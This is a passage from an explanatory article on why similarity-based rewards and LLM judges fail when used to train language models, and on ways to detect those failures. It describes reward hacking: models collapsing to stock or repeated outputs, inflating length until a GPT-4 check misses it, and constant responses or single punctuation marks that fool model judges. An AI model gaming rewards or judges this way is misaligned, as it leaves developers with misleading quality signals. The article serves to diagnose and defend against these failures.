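In the second repair, the team trained on two metrics at once. Combining BLEURT with BERTScore largely preserved the word-level scores and raised COMET and UniTE. Combining BLEURT with COMET raised COMET and UniTE by about 14.5% and kept the word-level scores about the same. Training on COMET alone had raised COMET by 13.4% but lowered BLEU by 14.8%. With either pair, output entropy returned to 11.55 bits, matching the reference translations, so the model no longer reused sentences.

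Combining metrics helps when they have different faults. The hotel review got a high BLEURT score, but the collapse had driven COMET and BERTScore below zero, so either could outweigh BLEURT. Two metrics that both underweight wrong numbers would not correct each other. Yan and colleagues tested these repairs in only one translation direction. In the Tibetan study, adding BLEU to the cosine and the script check lowered the final similarity from 0.72 to 0.62, though that measure favors a pure cosine reward.

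### Changing the encoder or the decision rule

Another approach keeps the cosine and changes how software computes or interprets it. Frias tried this on the deployed check that had missed all 56 changes of meaning. He pre-registered two repairs, fixing the method, predictions and pass mark before running them. The first replaced the encoder with mxbai, one of the two best in his controlled test. The second combined the cosine with word overlap in a formula, so that a high cosine would count for less when two texts shared most of their words.

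He fitted the formula on his balanced pairs and then tested it, unchanged, on two sets of rewritten instructions. One came from the same project, and the other from a separate session that had no access to his texts or code. The table also includes an earlier test of an entailment model, which reads two texts together and judges whether one follows from the other.

| Repair | Project's own set | Separately written set |
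|---|---|---|
| Better encoder | 0.485 | 0.433 |
| Cosine combined with word overlap | 0.750 | 0.533 |
| Entailment model (AUROC) | 0.831 | 0.533 |

Chance is 0.5 in every row. Frias had expected the better encoder to fail but had predicted that the combined formula would reach the pass mark of 0.70 on the separate set.

The formula failed because the relationship between word overlap and meaning changed from one set to the other. In the first set, faithful rewrites shared 11% to 50% of their words with the original, while harmful ones shared about 65% on average, so word overlap helped distinguish them. In the second set, faithful rewrites shared from 6% to 79%. A team that tested the formula only on its own examples would have thought it worked.

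Both sets are small, so the results are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the entailment model on the second set runs from 0.36 to 0.71, so the model could still be a moderately useful check. But Cao's adapter also improved much less when its training examples differed from the test. Reinforcement learning makes this problem harder because the model's wording changes as it trains, so a correction fitted to the starting model's outputs may not suit later ones.

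### Replacing similarity with a trained evaluator

PrefBERT, a learned metric built by Li and colleagues, takes the reference and the output together as input and predicts a quality rating, instead of comparing separate embeddings. The team trained it on about 19,000 answers already rated from 1 to 5, with the ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

They compared it with ROUGE-L, BERTScore and GRM-llama-3B, a larger reward model that reads the prompt and the answer but no reference. The table gives the share of answers rated 4 or 5. GPT-4 rated answers from models of two sizes, and four of the paper's authors rated answers from the larger models without seeing which model wrote each one.

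| Reward in training | GPT-4, 1.5B model | GPT-4, 3B model | People, 3B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 38.9% | 53.2% | 37.8% |
| ROUGE-L | 8.8% | 40.7% | 41.7% |
| BERTScore | 6.5% | 47.9% | 41.5% |
| PrefBERT | 65.4% | 70.7% | 51.0% |
| GRM-llama-3B | 65.7% | 71.6% | 31.7% |

Both GPT-4 and the human raters judged that training on PrefBERT improved the model. The evidence that training on BERTScore does harm is less consistent. GPT-4 rated the smaller model much worse after this training, but people rated the larger one slightly above the starting model. The human sample had at most 150 prompts, so gaps of a few points mean little, and even PrefBERT's lead of about 10 points over BERTScore could be partly chance. Formatting may also explain some of that lead. The PrefBERT-trained model used headings, lists and similar markup in 81% of its answers, compared with 24% for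 the BERTScore-trained model, and the raters often commented that such answers were easy to read.

The raters also described a kind of failure expected from the geometric argument. When asked to categorise machine learning, natural language processing and robotics, the models trained on ROUGE-L and BERTScore tended to give stock definitions of each term without sorting them. Li and colleagues suggest that the training signal was too weak, since the reward rose by only 0.05 for ROUGE-L and 0.25 for BERTScore. But 0.25 is a large rise for BERTScore, whose raw values usually fall in a narrow range. Perhaps the model did learn to raise its BERTScore, in part by giving stock definitions. The paper gives examples of generic answers but doesn't count them, so the evidence is only suggestive.

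PrefBERT could have universal outputs too. BLEURT, which has a similar design, failed badly as a reward. Li and colleagues saw no collapse in one training pass through about 29,500 prompts, but longer training might expose a weakness. PrefBERT also doesn't take the prompt as input, so, like the cosine, it depends entirely on the reference for information about the task.

The reward model without a reference failed in another way, because the model trained on it wrote longer and longer answers, reaching the 1,024-token limit by step 60. Its answers averaged 710 words, compared with 258 for the model trained on PrefBERT. GPT-4 rated the longer answers highest, but people rated them below the starting model's. A developer using GPT-4 to check for reward hacking would have missed it, because GPT-4 also scored longer answers higher.

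### Model judges and empty outputs

A large language model can directly check the dose, polarity and conditions in an answer, so it is an obvious replacement for the cosine. But such judges also reward outputs with no content. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) showed in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* that one constant response, unrelated to the questions, could win a large share of comparisons on popular benchmarks with model judges. They designed the response to confuse the judge, so it resembles Kaggle's nonsense strings more than a vague answer.

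*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a simpler weakness. Judges that compared an answer with a reference often accepted a single punctuation mark, or an opening phrase that introduced reasoning but gave none. A model in training is much more likely to produce outputs like these by chance than a crafted attack. Adding such empty answers to the judge's training data, labelled as wrong, greatly reduced the errors. This addresses the known failures, but training a model against the new judge may expose others.

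Zhao and colleagues made their judge harder to exploit by never showing it the trained model's output. The judge grades only the answers that the question-answering model draws from that output, and a separate rule scores refusals as zero. To score well, a constant output would have to lead the question-answering model to a different right answer for each text. Longer training runs showed that this reward still encouraged repetition.

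### Rewarding variety

If a model keeps giving the same answer, a developer might reward it for variety. *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) uses embeddings to do this. The model writes several responses to each prompt, and the reward is higher when their embeddings are more spread out.

The effect of a diversity reward depends on how it measures spread. In one test, the team asked models to recommend a city to visit and sampled 100 answers from each. The model trained with plain GRPO kept recommending the same city. When the team added a reward for the average distance between pairs of responses, two cities dominated the answers, because alternating between two distant answers already puts about half of all pairs far apart.

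The team's own method uses the determinant of the matrix of similarities between the responses. The determinant is the squared volume that the embeddings span, and it is zero if any two are identical. The team adds 1 to each diagonal entry to keep its logarithm finite. With this change, the determinant for four responses is 5 if all are identical, 9 if they form two perpendicular pairs of duplicates, and 16 if all four are perpendicular. This version produced the widest range of cities.

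Like the variety reward for image edits, this one never compares answers to different prompts. It can also favour irrelevant text, since an off-topic response is far from the others. A developer could counter that by multiplying the reward by the response's similarity to the prompt, but a model could raise that similarity by repeating the prompt and then adding irrelevant text.

### Cheap diagnostics

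A few hundred saved outputs and their references are enough to detect many of these failures, and the tests need no further training.

**Scoring a fixed output.** Comparing a vague sentence with the model's real attempts is also useful during training, when the best sentence to use is the model's own most common output. If that output, scored against every case, does about as well as the model's normal outputs, the reward no longer encourages the model to use the input.

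In a shuffled-reference test, the developer scores each output against its own reference and then against one from another case. The gap between the two average scores measures how much the outputs depend on the input in ways that affect the score. In the dosing example, if the other case always calls for a different dose, a model that names the right dose with probability p has a gap of 0.68 × (p − 0.25). The gap is zero for both random guesses and the generic output, so it doesn't distinguish ignorance from vagueness. Shuffling within a topic also exposes templates that fit the topic but not the individual case.

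**One test is to count reused outputs.** Yan and colleagues did this with entropy, the sum of −f · log₂ f over all the different texts, where f is the share of outputs that are a particular text. Zhao and colleagues ignore capitals and spacing when they compare outputs, which would merge the two versions of the hotel review. Replacing every name and number with a placeholder would also catch templates in which only the details change. The references need the same count, because some tasks call for the same answer many times.

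None of these tests detects a wrong dose or a missing "not". To catch such errors, Frias recommends testing with pairs of texts that share wording but differ in meaning, and pairs that share meaning but differ in wording. He looked for such pairs in the test suites of four software components that rely on cosine cutoffs and found none.
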